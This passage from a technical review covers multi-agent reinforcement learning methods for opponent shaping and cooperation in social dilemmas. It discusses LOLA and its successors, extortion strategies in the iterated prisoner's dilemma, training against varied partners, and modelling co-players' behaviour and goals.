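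On this evidence, agents have no reason to keep adding orders of anticipation, but the table covers only learners that follow local gradients. Foerster and colleagues warned that an adversary using global search might still exploit LOLA, and a later method did exploit it.

### When both agents assume a naive partner

When two LOLA agents play each other, each models the other as taking a naive learning step. This model is wrong because the other's step also includes a shaping term. The agents still cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), but *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple game in which mutual shaping does harm.

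In the tandem game, two riders face in opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. Rider 1 tries to minimise the loss (x + y)² − 2x, and rider 2 tries to minimise (x + y)² − 2y. The squared term penalises forces that don't cancel, and the linear term reflects that pedalling forwards is easier. Naive learners with a small step size α settle at x + y = 1, where the two losses add up to 0.

At that point, a LOLA rider expects that if it raises its own force by 1, the other rider will lower its force by 2α, which would cut the first rider's loss by 4α. Both riders therefore push harder, and neither lowers its force as the other expected. At α = 0.1, x + y ends up at 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

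They compared LOLA with LookAhead, an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser (2010). A LookAhead agent also predicts the co-player's next step but assumes it cannot influence that step. Mathematically, it drops the shaping term and keeps the term that Foerster and colleagues left out. LookAhead agents stay at x + y = 1 because the predicted step there is zero. In the IPD, they mostly defect.

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) takes the LookAhead step and adds the shaping term with a weight between 0 and 1. Two rules set the weight, and the agent uses the lower value:

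1. If the shaping term points against the LookAhead step, the weight is low enough that the combined step still points broadly in the LookAhead direction.
2. If the players' own gradients are close to zero, the weight is the square of the gradients' combined length, so shaping fades out near a resting point.

Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to a stable resting point of the naive learning dynamics if it starts nearby and takes small enough steps. The proof does not guarantee that this resting point is a good one. In their experiments, SOS matched the naive learners' losses in the tandem game and was almost indistinguishable from LOLA in the IPD, where both mostly learned tit-for-tat.

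SOS still leaves each agent with a false picture of the other. Consistent LOLA (COLA), from Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, addresses this directly. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two players' update rules. The rules are consistent if

f₁ = α · ∂/∂θ₁ V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = α · ∂/∂θ₂ V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂).

Each player then anticipates the step that the other actually takes. One way to look for such rules is to keep raising the order of LOLA until the updates stop changing, but they may never stop. In the tandem game with α = 1, starting from x + y = 1, a naive rider's step is 0, while first-order LOLA gives a step of 4, second-order 12 and third-order 28. COLA instead trains two neural networks, one for each update rule, to make the two sides of the equations match.

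Letcher and colleagues had suspected that the false assumption caused the arrogance. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent agents can be arrogant too. In the tandem game with α = 1, one consistent pair of rules pushes the riders away from every point where x + y = 1. Consistency does help in a simple game where LOLA and SOS diverge whenever α is above 1, because every linear consistent rule converges there at any α.

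The IPD results also suggest that the false assumption is not the main obstacle to cooperation. With an assumed step size of 0.03, LOLA's measured inconsistency was only 0.002, because shaping barely changes such small steps, yet all the methods tested at that step size defected. With a step size of 1, COLA agents came close to the highest joint reward by playing noisy tit-for-tat. The trained networks are only approximately consistent, and at the smaller step size their inconsistency was 0.16, higher than LOLA's.

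The objection is strongest in Chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version where a crash costs each driver 100 and a lone driver who goes straight gains 1. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 against each other. From most random starting policies, a single update leads a LOLA agent to drive straight with high probability to make the other swerve. When both agents do this, they crash.

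Even here, inconsistency cannot be the whole explanation. Willi and colleagues found that LOLA and SOS crashed when they used the first-order expansion. COLA agents swerved, and so did LOLA agents without the expansion when their assumed step size was high, even though both versions of LOLA make the same false assumption about the partner.

### Removing the dependence on parameters

LOLA has a separate problem when neural networks represent the policies. The effect of a gradient step depends on how an agent parameterizes its policy, as well as on the policy itself. Suppose two agents have the same policy, but one computes its probability of cooperating from θ and the other from 2θ. With the same small learning rate, a gradient step changes the second agent's log-odds of cooperating four times as much. A LOLA agent that wrongly assumes the first form will therefore underestimate how much its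 co-player's policy is about to change.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that the way a policy is parameterised can change the outcome of learning as well as its speed. They rewrote memory-one policies so that one of the five parameters also shifted the other four. The agents could still express all the same policies, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat in any run. In another test, two networks started with identical behaviour but different weights, and a single LOLA update made them behave very differently from each other.

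Their remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures the size of an update by how much behaviour changes. The agent chooses new parameters θ₁′ to maximise

V₁(θ₁′, θ₂′) − β · KL(old policy ‖ new policy),

where θ₂′ is the co-player's predicted response to θ₁′, calculated in the same way with a penalty on changes in its behaviour. Since the formula refers only to policies and rewards, agents that behave identically make identical updates, provided that the best update is unique. The exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so in practice the agent approximates it with many gradient steps.

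Zhao and colleagues tested networks that took the full history of play as input, in an IPD where cooperating gave the co-player about twice the reward that the agent gave up. POLA agents almost always cooperated with one another and defected against a program that always defects. LOLA agents often learned to defect. In a Coin Game on a three-by-three grid, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative reward, while LOLA agents soon defected. Zhao and colleagues caution that these LOLA results are not directly comparable with the original ones, but the results suggest that the 80% figure may not hold under other conditions.

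POLA also made it easier to use an estimated model of the co-player. An agent can fit any kind of network to the co-player's observed moves, because the update depends only on the behaviour the network predicts. POLA agents with such models did about as well in the IPD as those with direct access to each other's parameters, and they did only slightly worse in the Coin Game. They still needed to know the co-player's rewards and the rules of the game, and each update required many simulated games.

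### Learning to shape from experience

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes three limits of LOLA. It requires the co-player's learning rule, it relies on noisy second derivatives, and it looks only one step ahead. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), by Lu and colleagues, avoids all three by treating the whole course of learning as a game of its own:

1. Both players start with random policies and play an episode of the underlying game.
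2. The co-player updates its policy by its own learning rule.
3. The M-FOS agent looks at both players' latest policies and chooses its next policy.
4. After 100 such updates, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the way the agent chooses its policies, to increase its total reward over all the episodes.

The agent learns by trial and error which sequences of policies lead the co-player to behave in ways that increase the agent's own reward, without calculating how the co-player learns. In larger games, where policies have too many parameters to choose directly, the agent takes recordings of recent play as input and passes a signal to a second network that chooses the moves.

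Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in the IPD with two optimisers. One was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations. The other was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method that limits the size of each policy change. M-FOS's reward comes first:

| Co-player | Trained with PPO | Trained with genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
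| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |

The paper's main results use the better optimiser for each pairing, so they show M-FOS exploiting LOLA, as Foerster and colleagues had feared a global search might. This happened only with the genetic algorithm, and the two agents cooperated on equal terms when M-FOS used PPO.

The naive learner's −2.14 is less than it would have earned by always defecting. M-FOS first plays something like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates. It then alternates between defecting and rewarding cooperation on unequal terms. The learner adjusts gradually, so it often keeps cooperating after M-FOS switches to defection.

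A co-player that responds immediately is harder to exploit. Lu and colleagues built one that could see M-FOS's next policy and calculate a best reply to it. M-FOS still earned −0.71 with a strategy close to extortion. An extortion strategy makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gain for the extortioner.

Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 against each other and mostly played tit-for-tat. Neither assumes a false learning rule for the other, which answers the consistency objection, but each is in effect a naive learner one level up. Lu and colleagues note that such learners are unstable and sensitive to their starting policies, so they first trained each agent against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The cooperation in self-play comes from both M-FOS and this training schedule.

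### Shaping through value estimates

M-FOS needs many complete runs of its co-player's learning. Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (LOQA; Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) needs less computation because it doesn't predict any learning steps. It assumes that the co-player chooses action b in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q₂(s, b)), where Q₂(s, b) is the co-player's expected return from that action.

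The agent can influence those returns. If it defects more often after the co-player defects, the co-player's return from defecting falls and, by assumption, the co-player becomes less likely to defect. LOQA estimates this effect from ordinary play and adds it to the policy gradient.

In the three-by-three Coin Game, LOQA agents earned 0.3 per step with each other, where full cooperation gives 0.35, and −0.05 against a program that always defects. POLA did about as well against the defector, at −0.03, but took eight hours to train, while LOQA took two on the same type of processor. On larger grids, an agent needs several moves to retaliate, so agents rarely discover through random play that retaliation is useful. All three LOQA runs met a strict standard for reciprocal cooperation on grids up to six by six, and two of three did so at seven by seven. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid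 larger than three by three. However, Aghajohari and colleagues set that standard with LOQA's high rewards on large grids in mind, and they designed two easier ones for all three methods to pass.

LOQA's agents also tended to forget how to retaliate. After long training in the IPD, both players cooperated in almost every round, so they had little defection to learn from and became less likely to punish it. In the Coin Game, the agents trained against a store of up to 10,000 of their own earlier versions, which made them more cooperative with one another and harder for defectors to exploit.

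Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a small change in the standard policy gradient. Let A₁(t) be how much better the players' moves at step t turned out for the agent than it expected in that state, and A₂(t) the same for the co-player. This use of "advantage" differs from the earlier one, which compared cooperating with defecting. An ordinary learner makes its action more probable in proportion to A₁(t). An Advantage Alignment agent replaces A₁(t) with

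A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k, and β determines how strongly the co-player's choices respond to its expected returns. The bracket records whether the interaction has recently gone better or worse than the agent expected. Its sign and the sign of A₂(t) determine the effect of the added term:

| Earlier steps, for the agent | Current moves, for the co-player | Agent's current action becomes |
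|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Better than expected | More probable |
| Better than expected | Worse than expected | Less probable |
| Worse than expected | Better than expected | Less probable |
| Worse than expected | Worse than expected | More probable |

The formula includes the past because the agent's response at step t affects the return the co-player gets from its earlier actions. If the co-player defects unexpectedly, the bracket turns negative. If the agent then defects, A₂(t) is likely to be negative too. The product of the two is then positive, so the agent becomes more likely to retaliate in similar situations. This lowers the co-player's return from defecting, which gives it a reason to defect less.

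Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term is, apart from a scaling factor, a sum of products of the two players' advantages. LOLA's update also has this form under an idealised parameterisation. They also prove that the shaping term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, which avoids the arrogance seen in the tandem game. But always-defect is one of those equilibria, so the term does not push agents that have already settled there towards cooperation.

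In a 16-round iterated prisoner's dilemma, networks with access to the full history learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment agents performed much like LOQA agents. The rule also extends to larger groups. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the agent multiplies its own past advantages by the sum of all the other players' current ones.

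### What each method needs to know

The later methods do without the co-player's parameters, but most still require its rewards.

| Method | Information about the co-player | Assumption about the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA and SOS | Parameters, or an estimate of them, and rewards | Takes naive gradient steps of a known size |
| COLA | Parameters and rewards | Shapes in return, by a consistent rule |
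| POLA | Policy, or a model fitted to its moves, and rewards | Raises its reward while limiting changes in behaviour |
| M-FOS | Current policy in matrix games; rewards and observed play in the Coin Game | No particular learning rule, but training requires repeated runs against it |
| LOQA | Rewards, to estimate its action values | Chooses actions according to their value |
| Advantage Alignment | Rewards, to estimate its advantages | Seeks its own reward and chooses actions according to their value |

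The entry for M-FOS follows *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which lists what earlier shaping methods observe.

Researchers usually have this information because they run both learners themselves. An agent that meets an unfamiliar co-player can observe its moves but may have to guess its rewards. Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a bargaining game where players normally keep their valuations private. They made the valuations public because their agents would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over ordinary learners. Three other methods, SHAPER, COALA-PG and Lee and colleagues' DUOS, act on the agent's own history, without access to the co-player's parameters or rewards.

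## The case for training against varied partners

LOLA and its successors build assumptions about the co-player into the agent's update rule, but a team at Google argues that the choice of training partners matters more. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents cooperated with one another when they also trained against naive learners, but defected when they trained only among themselves. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) replaced the naive learners with partners that follow random fixed policies, and found that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to cooperate. Both papers attribute the cooperation to extortion. An agent that adapts to its partner can be extorted, and two agents that try to extort each other push each other towards cooperation.

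### How extortion works

An extortioner rewards its co-player for cooperating but keeps most of the gain. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a memory-one player can enforce such a division exactly, whatever the co-player does. With the IPD payoffs used so far, an extortioner using the strategy in the first row below gains three times as much as its co-player, relative to mutual defection. The table lists the extortioner's last move before the co-player's.

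| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cooperating next | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| That probability minus the last move (C = 1, D = 0) | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Own gain minus three times the co-player's gain | −2 | −7 | 5 | 0 |

Gains are payoffs measured from −2, the payoff for mutual defection. The second row shows how much the extortioner's chance of cooperating rises or falls from one round to the next. That chance must stay between 0 and 1, so over a long game these changes average zero. Every number in the third row is ten times the number above it, so the third row averages zero too. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times the co-player's. Press and Dyson called such strategies zero-determinant strategies because they derived them by setting a determinant to zero.

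The co-player can affect only how much there is to divide:

| Co-player's policy | Extortioner's average reward | Co-player's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | −2 | −2 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | −1.36 | −1.79 |
| Always cooperates | −0.71 | −1.57 |

Each cooperative move adds 1 to the joint reward. With an extortion factor of 3, the co-player receives a quarter of the joint gain, so it does best by always cooperating. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with an extortion factor of 1, and gives both players equal gains. Higher factors give the co-player less reason to cooperate. At a factor of 10, full cooperation raises its reward only from −2 to −1.86.

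Press and Dyson also simulated a co-player that changes its policy in small steps to raise its own score. They used an extortion factor of 5 and payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In every run, the co-player ended up cooperating fully, which gave it 1.59 and the extortioner 3.94. A co-player that expects the extortioner to change its strategy in response can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, and hold out for a better share.

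People sometimes refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every person they met but earned less than the generous co-players, because people gave up some of their own reward to punish them. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortioners earned more than generous co-players in long games where people knew they were playing a computer.

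Extortioners also do badly against each other. If each has to gain three times as much as the other, neither can gain anything, and two copies of the strategy above end up permanently defecting against each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) concludes that such strategies do not last in an evolving population. Even extortioners that could recognise one another would have only a short-lived advantage, because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition.

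### Three findings about learning-aware agents

Meulemans and colleagues studied extortion among learners in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with memory-one policies and exact gradients. The learning-aware agent adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over all of a naive learner's gradient steps.

The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues fitted the zero-determinant formula to 64 learned policies and found that it described these well, but not random policies. They did not expect an exact match, because the formula ignores discounting and the time the naive learner takes to adapt.

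Two agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other. The zero-determinant relation suggests why. Against a fixed extortioner, a player's gain is a constant share of the joint gain, so it can raise its own reward only by increasing total cooperation. If both players follow this incentive, both start to cooperate more. The relation no longer holds exactly once the policies change, so it explains the direction of the first learning steps but doesn't guarantee that the agents reach full cooperation. The finding also helps explain why M-FOS agents succeeded in self-play, since Lu and colleagues had first trained them against naive learners.

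Learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another when each trained in a mixed group, against both naive learners and other learning-aware agents, but they stayed in mutual defection when they trained only against each other. Always defecting is no longer an equilibrium in the mixed group. An agent gains by sometimes cooperating after a round in which it defected and its co-player cooperated, because this rewards naive learners for cooperating. Agents that started with only a 1% chance of cooperating escaped defection this way.

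Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in the mixed group either. Agents that started with it moved to policies that made naive learners cooperate sooner, while still cooperating fully with one another.

The comparison with the unmixed group shows that these agents need some incentive to shape how others learn, but not that the incentive has to come from naive partners. When two learning-aware agents meet in this experiment, neither sees the other learn, so each follows the ordinary gradient of its own reward. Without naive learners, nothing in the training rewards an agent for influencing how others learn, and the group is in effect made up of naive learners. LOQA agents, whose update rule contains a shaping term, cooperated without naive partners.

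### Why batches matter

Meulemans and colleagues developed co-agent learning-aware policy gradients (COALA-PG) to apply these findings to neural networks. The agent's network receives a long history covering many episodes, so it can detect how a co-player changes between them. The method does not require knowing the co-player's learning rule or computing second derivatives.

The main difficulty is that naive learners usually update from a batch of games. Suppose a learner plays B games in parallel, averages what it has learned from them, and starts the next episode of all B games with its new policy. An action in one game affects only that game until the update. Afterwards it affects all of them, but only slightly, because each game contributes only 1/B of the average.

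COALA-PG makes an action more or less probable in proportion to

(1/B) · (R_now + R_later),

where R_now is the agent's reward from the rest of the current episode in the same game, and R_later is its reward from all later episodes, added up over all B games. The gradient is the sum of these contributions over every action in every game.

Suppose a defection in a batch of 16 games earns the agent 1 extra point now but makes the naive learner a little less cooperative, which later lowers the agent's score by 0.1 in each of the 16 games. The agent loses 0.6 points overall. COALA-PG gives the defection a weight of (1 − 1.6)/16, or about −0.04, so the agent becomes less likely to defect.

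M-FOS, as Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed it from its public code, divides later rewards by the batch size B but not current ones. It gives the same defection a weight of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent becomes more likely to defect. A method that treats each game separately makes the same error, because it counts only 0.1 of the 1.6 points lost. Under both methods, the incentive to shape the co-player weakens as the batch grows.

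Meulemans and colleagues tested this in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, using batches of 16 games and 20 episodes of 10 rounds. When trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG agents first lowered the learners' defection rate, then exploited them towards the end. M-FOS agents defected from the start and earned less. In mixed groups, where three quarters of the partners were naive, COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another, although they were not told which kind of partner they faced. M-FOS agents and agents that treated games separately ended up defecting. COALA-PG agents also ended up defecting when they had no naive partners.

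When COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained together, again alongside naive learners, both averaged about −1.15, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation. An agent whose own update rule leads to defection can therefore learn to cooperate if its partner shapes it well.

### Why LOLA cooperates

The account of Meulemans and colleagues also offers a reason why LOLA agents cooperate even though each wrongly assumes the other is naive. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its co-player's current policy. If the agent looks only one or a few steps ahead, the simulated learner stays close to the actual co-player, which is itself trying to shape others. The agent therefore has an incentive both to shape its co-player and to respond well to being shaped. In the mixed group, these two incentives came from different partners.

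If the agent looks many steps ahead, the simulated learner moves far from the actual co-player, and only the incentive to shape the co-player's learning remains. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned low rewards when they looked many steps ahead.

The two LOLA agents earned low rewards because they were trying to extort each other, which leaves both with little, as it does for two zero-determinant extortioners. To check whether the agents had instead learned to defect unconditionally, Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy learned with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner into cooperating on unequal terms.

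Looking further ahead helps an agent exploit a naive learner, but two agents that both do so can end up worse off than if they had looked only one step ahead. Combining the LOLA gradient with the ordinary gradient of the agent's reward against its actual co-player improved the outcome. At 20 look-ahead steps, the combined update weighted the LOLA gradient at 40% and the ordinary one at 60%.

### A simplified Cleanup

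Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 5 by 4 squares. One edge column is the river and the opposite one is the orchard. At each step, a new patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35 if there is room. An apple appears with probability 1 when the river is clean, 2/3 when it holds one patch of dirt, 1/3 when it holds two, and 0 when it holds three or more. Players clean a patch or pick an apple by moving onto its square. A player can also zap the other from up to two squares away. A zap succeeds 90% of the time and freezes the target for five steps.

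COALA-PG agents earned more against naive learners than did agents trained with M-FOS or the method that treats games separately. They took advantage of the naive learners by influencing them to zap less and do more than half of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did with the other agents, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew.

In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents also earned more with one another than the other agents did. They shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. The naive partners in this experiment began each run as copies of the current learning-aware agents, because learning the game from scratch would have taken them too long. The test therefore shows that COALA-PG works when cooperation takes a sequence of moves, but not that agents could learn the game and its social side at the same time when their partners are truly inexperienced.

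### Cooperation without naive learners

COALA-PG requires partners that update between episodes and an agent that can observe them changing. Weis and colleagues removed both requirements. In their setup, each episode is one 100-round IPD game, and a recurrent neural network chooses each move from the history of that game.

In half the episodes, the partner is another learning agent. In the other half, it is a fixed memory-one policy whose five cooperation probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has.

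An agent has little direct reason to cooperate with random partners. Cooperating earns more reward than defecting only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by about 0.5 or more, and only about one random partner in eight responds that strongly. To earn a high reward, the agent has to infer from each partner's moves how that partner responds, then defect against most partners and cooperate with the few that reciprocate. This is in-context learning, because the agent adapts during the game while its network's weights stay the same.

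Weis and colleagues trained agents with a standard actor-critic algorithm and with their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). Over 10 random seeds, learning agents of both kinds came to cooperate with one another. The explanation is that each agent has two roles. Within a game, it adapts to its partner much as a naive learner would. Between games, updates to its weights can teach it to take advantage of how others adapt. Weis and colleagues tested the steps of this explanation separately:

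1. They trained a PPI agent only against random partners. When it then played particular fixed strategies, it moved to the best response within the game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by steering the way it adapted during each game.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other into more cooperation within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.
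4. They examined agents partway through training in the mixed pool. The agents tried to extort each other early in a game, and cooperation rose later in it.

The evidence for the second and third steps is clearer for PPI than for the actor-critic agents. The PPI extortioner earned more than its opponent, but its average of about −1.1 per round was slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The actor-critic extortioner averaged about −0.75, but its irregular play looked more like a complex way of exploiting one particular network than a regular extortion strategy.

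In the third step, pairs of actor-critic agents moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible cause is that these pairs no longer met random partners, so they had less need to keep adapting. Similarly, LOQA agents lost the ability to retaliate when they met too little defection.

### When more information leads to defection

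Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways to find out what the cooperation depended on. First, they removed the random partners and trained each agent against a single other learner. Both algorithms ended in mutual defection. For the actor-critic agents, only the partners had changed. PPI agents begin by learning to predict 200,000 sample games, and in this test those games also changed, from play between memory-one policies to random moves. We therefore can't separate the effect of the partners from that of the sample games in the PPI result.

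The other test still used random partners, but at the start of every game each agent received a label describing its partner. The label listed all five of the partner's cooperation probabilities if the partner was a fixed policy, and was all zeros if the partner was another learner. Both algorithms again ended in mutual defection.

The labelled agents met the same kinds of partner in the same proportions as the agents that cooperated. Random partners therefore produce cooperation because an agent has to learn about its partner from the partner's behaviour, not simply because the agent gets more varied experience or more examples of cooperative moves.

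An agent that is told its partner's identity can play the best response to a fixed policy from the first round and treat games against learners as a separate problem. In those games, it doesn't need to adapt to what its partner does, so the partner has nothing to gain by rewarding cooperation, and the two are in the same position as a pair of naive learners. An agent without this information cannot separate the two kinds of game, so it also adapts to other learners, and they can influence it.

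Agents given accurate labels ended up with less reward than agents without them, which is strong evidence against the general claim that agents cooperate better when they know more about one another. But the effect depends on what the information replaces. The labels removed the need to respond to the partner at all, whereas direct access to each other's parameters made LOLA agents more cooperative in the Coin Game because it helped them influence each other.

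The experiment did not test what happens when learners can see each other's policies, because the label for a learner contained nothing about its policy or how it was learning. Every agent also received labels, so the results do not show whether a single agent with labels would do better than partners without them. If it would, each agent would have a reason to acquire labels, even though all of them are worse off when everyone has them.

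### Agents that predict themselves

PPI trains one network to predict the agent's observations, its rewards and its own next action. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the value Q(a) of each action a. It then plays a with a probability proportional to

p(a) · exp(βQ(a)),

where p(a) is the probability that the network gave to the agent taking that action, and β is 0.01. This is the same rule that a KL penalty produces, with the agent's own predicted behaviour as the reference policy. An action worth 10 points more than the alternative therefore has odds about 10% higher than the network predicted. After 20,000 new games, the network trains again on all the games so far, and its predictions come to include the improved behaviour. Training consists of 30 such phases.

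The method is based on a theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent treats itself as part of the world it predicts. Its own action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. The paper's example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. If the agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, as in a Nash equilibrium, it does better by defecting. But if it expects the copy to make the same choice, it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates because that gives the higher reward.

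An embedded equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent expects to gain by deviating, once it accounts for such similarities. In the subjective version, each agent relies on its own predictions, which must match actual play but may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues prove that idealised agents of this kind approach a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games, provided that their initial beliefs give some probability to the truth, including the truth about their own behaviour. Weis and colleagues prove that PPI agents whose predictions have become perfect are consistent with such an equilibrium.

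Neither proof shows that agents will cooperate. Two agents that always defect also meet the subjective definition if each predicts that cooperating would lead to the lowest possible reward from then on. Because they never cooperate, they never test that prediction. The actor-critic agents cooperated in the mixed pool without predicting their own actions, so the main result does not depend on this theory.

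### One game and one pool of partners

Weis and colleagues tested their method only in the two-player IPD, with small networks. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, which they considered close enough to an open-ended game for networks of this size. With more capable learners, cooperation might unravel backward from the known last round. In a two-player game, an agent can also reward or punish its partner without affecting anyone else, which is harder in a group.

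Weis and colleagues also chose the pool of partners. Random memory-one policies vary enough that an agent has to learn how each one behaves, whereas a pool of partners that always defect would teach it only to defect. The researchers report results for one distribution of fixed policies, which they used in half of the episodes. They do not establish how much variety is necessary, or whether agents would still learn to cooperate if their partners were other trained agents that behave similarly.

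## The case for modelling what others do, believe and want

The agents of Weis and colleagues learned to adapt to their partners without any component built for that purpose. Other researchers give an agent an explicit model of its co-player's behaviour, goals or beliefs. Such a model covers how the co-player plays now, not how learning will change it. (LOLA agents that estimate their co-player's parameters also fit a behaviour model, but only to predict the next learning step.)

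Many of these methods also change the agent's reward, for example by adding a penalty for letting others down. This change can produce cooperation by itself, so an experimenter who wants to attribute cooperation to the model of other agents has to remove or damage that model while keeping the new reward.

### What a forecast is worth

A selfish agent that can perfectly forecast its co-player's move in a single-round prisoner's dilemma will still defect, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the co-player does.

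In the Stag Hunt where a hare is worth 3 and a shared stag 4, the forecast helps both players. If half of all co-players hunt stag, an agent without a forecast does best by hunting hare, which earns it 3. With a forecast, it joins the stag hunters it meets and averages 3.5, and those stag hunters earn 4 instead of 0.

In Chicken, an agent that predicts that the other driver will swerve drives straight. It gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get by swerving too, and the other driver's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

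In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), an agent needs to know how the co-player's next move depends on its own, because cooperating is the better choice only if the co-player reciprocates strongly enough. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, while always-cooperate ignores it. As long as both players cooperate, the two strategies produce identical moves, so a model that only counts past cooperation makes the same prediction for both. With a model that captures the difference, a selfish agent cooperates with tit-for-tat and exploits always-cooperate.

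### Building a model from observed moves

The simplest behaviour model is a table of how often the co-player has made each move after each recent history. Such tables become too large when histories are long or the game has many states. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, use a neural network with three parts instead:

1. An encoder reads the states and both players' moves step by step and keeps a running memory of them.
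2. An inference network turns this memory into a probability distribution over a latent variable, a list of numbers that summarises how the co-player is behaving. Nobody specifies in advance what the numbers mean.
3. A prediction network takes the latent variable, the current state and a move the agent is considering. It outputs a probability for each of the co-player's possible moves.

Training penalises the network for giving a low probability to the co-player's actual move, and for letting the latent variable change abruptly between steps. Morri and colleagues describe the output as a prediction of how the co-player responds to the agent's move. But when both players move at once, the co-player cannot react to the agent's move in the same round, so the network can learn only which moves tend to occur together.

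A goal model assumes that the co-player is trying to get somewhere. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, use one in a Stag Hunt on a 20-by-20 grid with several stags and hares. Each agent begins by treating every animal as an equally likely target for each of the others. When another agent moves, the observer multiplies the probability of each target by the likelihood of that move given the target, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The likelihood is proportional to

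exp(−10d),

where d is the distance to the target after the move. Suppose one animal stands directly to the left of an agent and another directly to the right. A single step left makes the left-hand animal about e²⁰, or 500 million, times as likely a target as the other. One move can therefore reverse the observer's belief completely.

To choose its own target, the agent simulates the rest of the episode 15 times. In each simulation, it draws a target for every other agent from its current beliefs and assumes they mostly head for those targets. It then pursues the animal that gives it the highest average reward. Huang, Ling and colleagues take this planning step from work by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) on hierarchical opponent modelling, in which the agent first infers others' goals and then predicts their moves from those goals. This approach leaves the agent's reward unchanged, so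 it can promote cooperation only by improving the agent's selfish best reply to the others.

### Changing rewards without a model

Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues brought to these games in 2018, changes the reward and predicts nothing. Each agent sees what everyone earns and keeps a running total e of each player's recent rewards. In a game with N players, agent i then maximises its own reward minus two penalties:

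α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) + β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0),

where the sums run over the other players j. The first penalty is for being behind and the second for being ahead.

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector finishes 3 points ahead of the cooperator. A penalty of β for each point of lead makes defecting against a cooperator worth −3β, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating when β is above 1/3. Defecting is still the best reply to a defector. A penalty this large therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game like the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

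Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, reran this method in Cleanup with five agents. The group's total return was 964, compared with 248 for ordinary learners. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others' returns with a preference for equality. In Cleanup and in a game about overharvesting apples, their agents earned more in total than inequity-averse agents and shared the returns more equally. These agents, too, received everyone's rewards directly.

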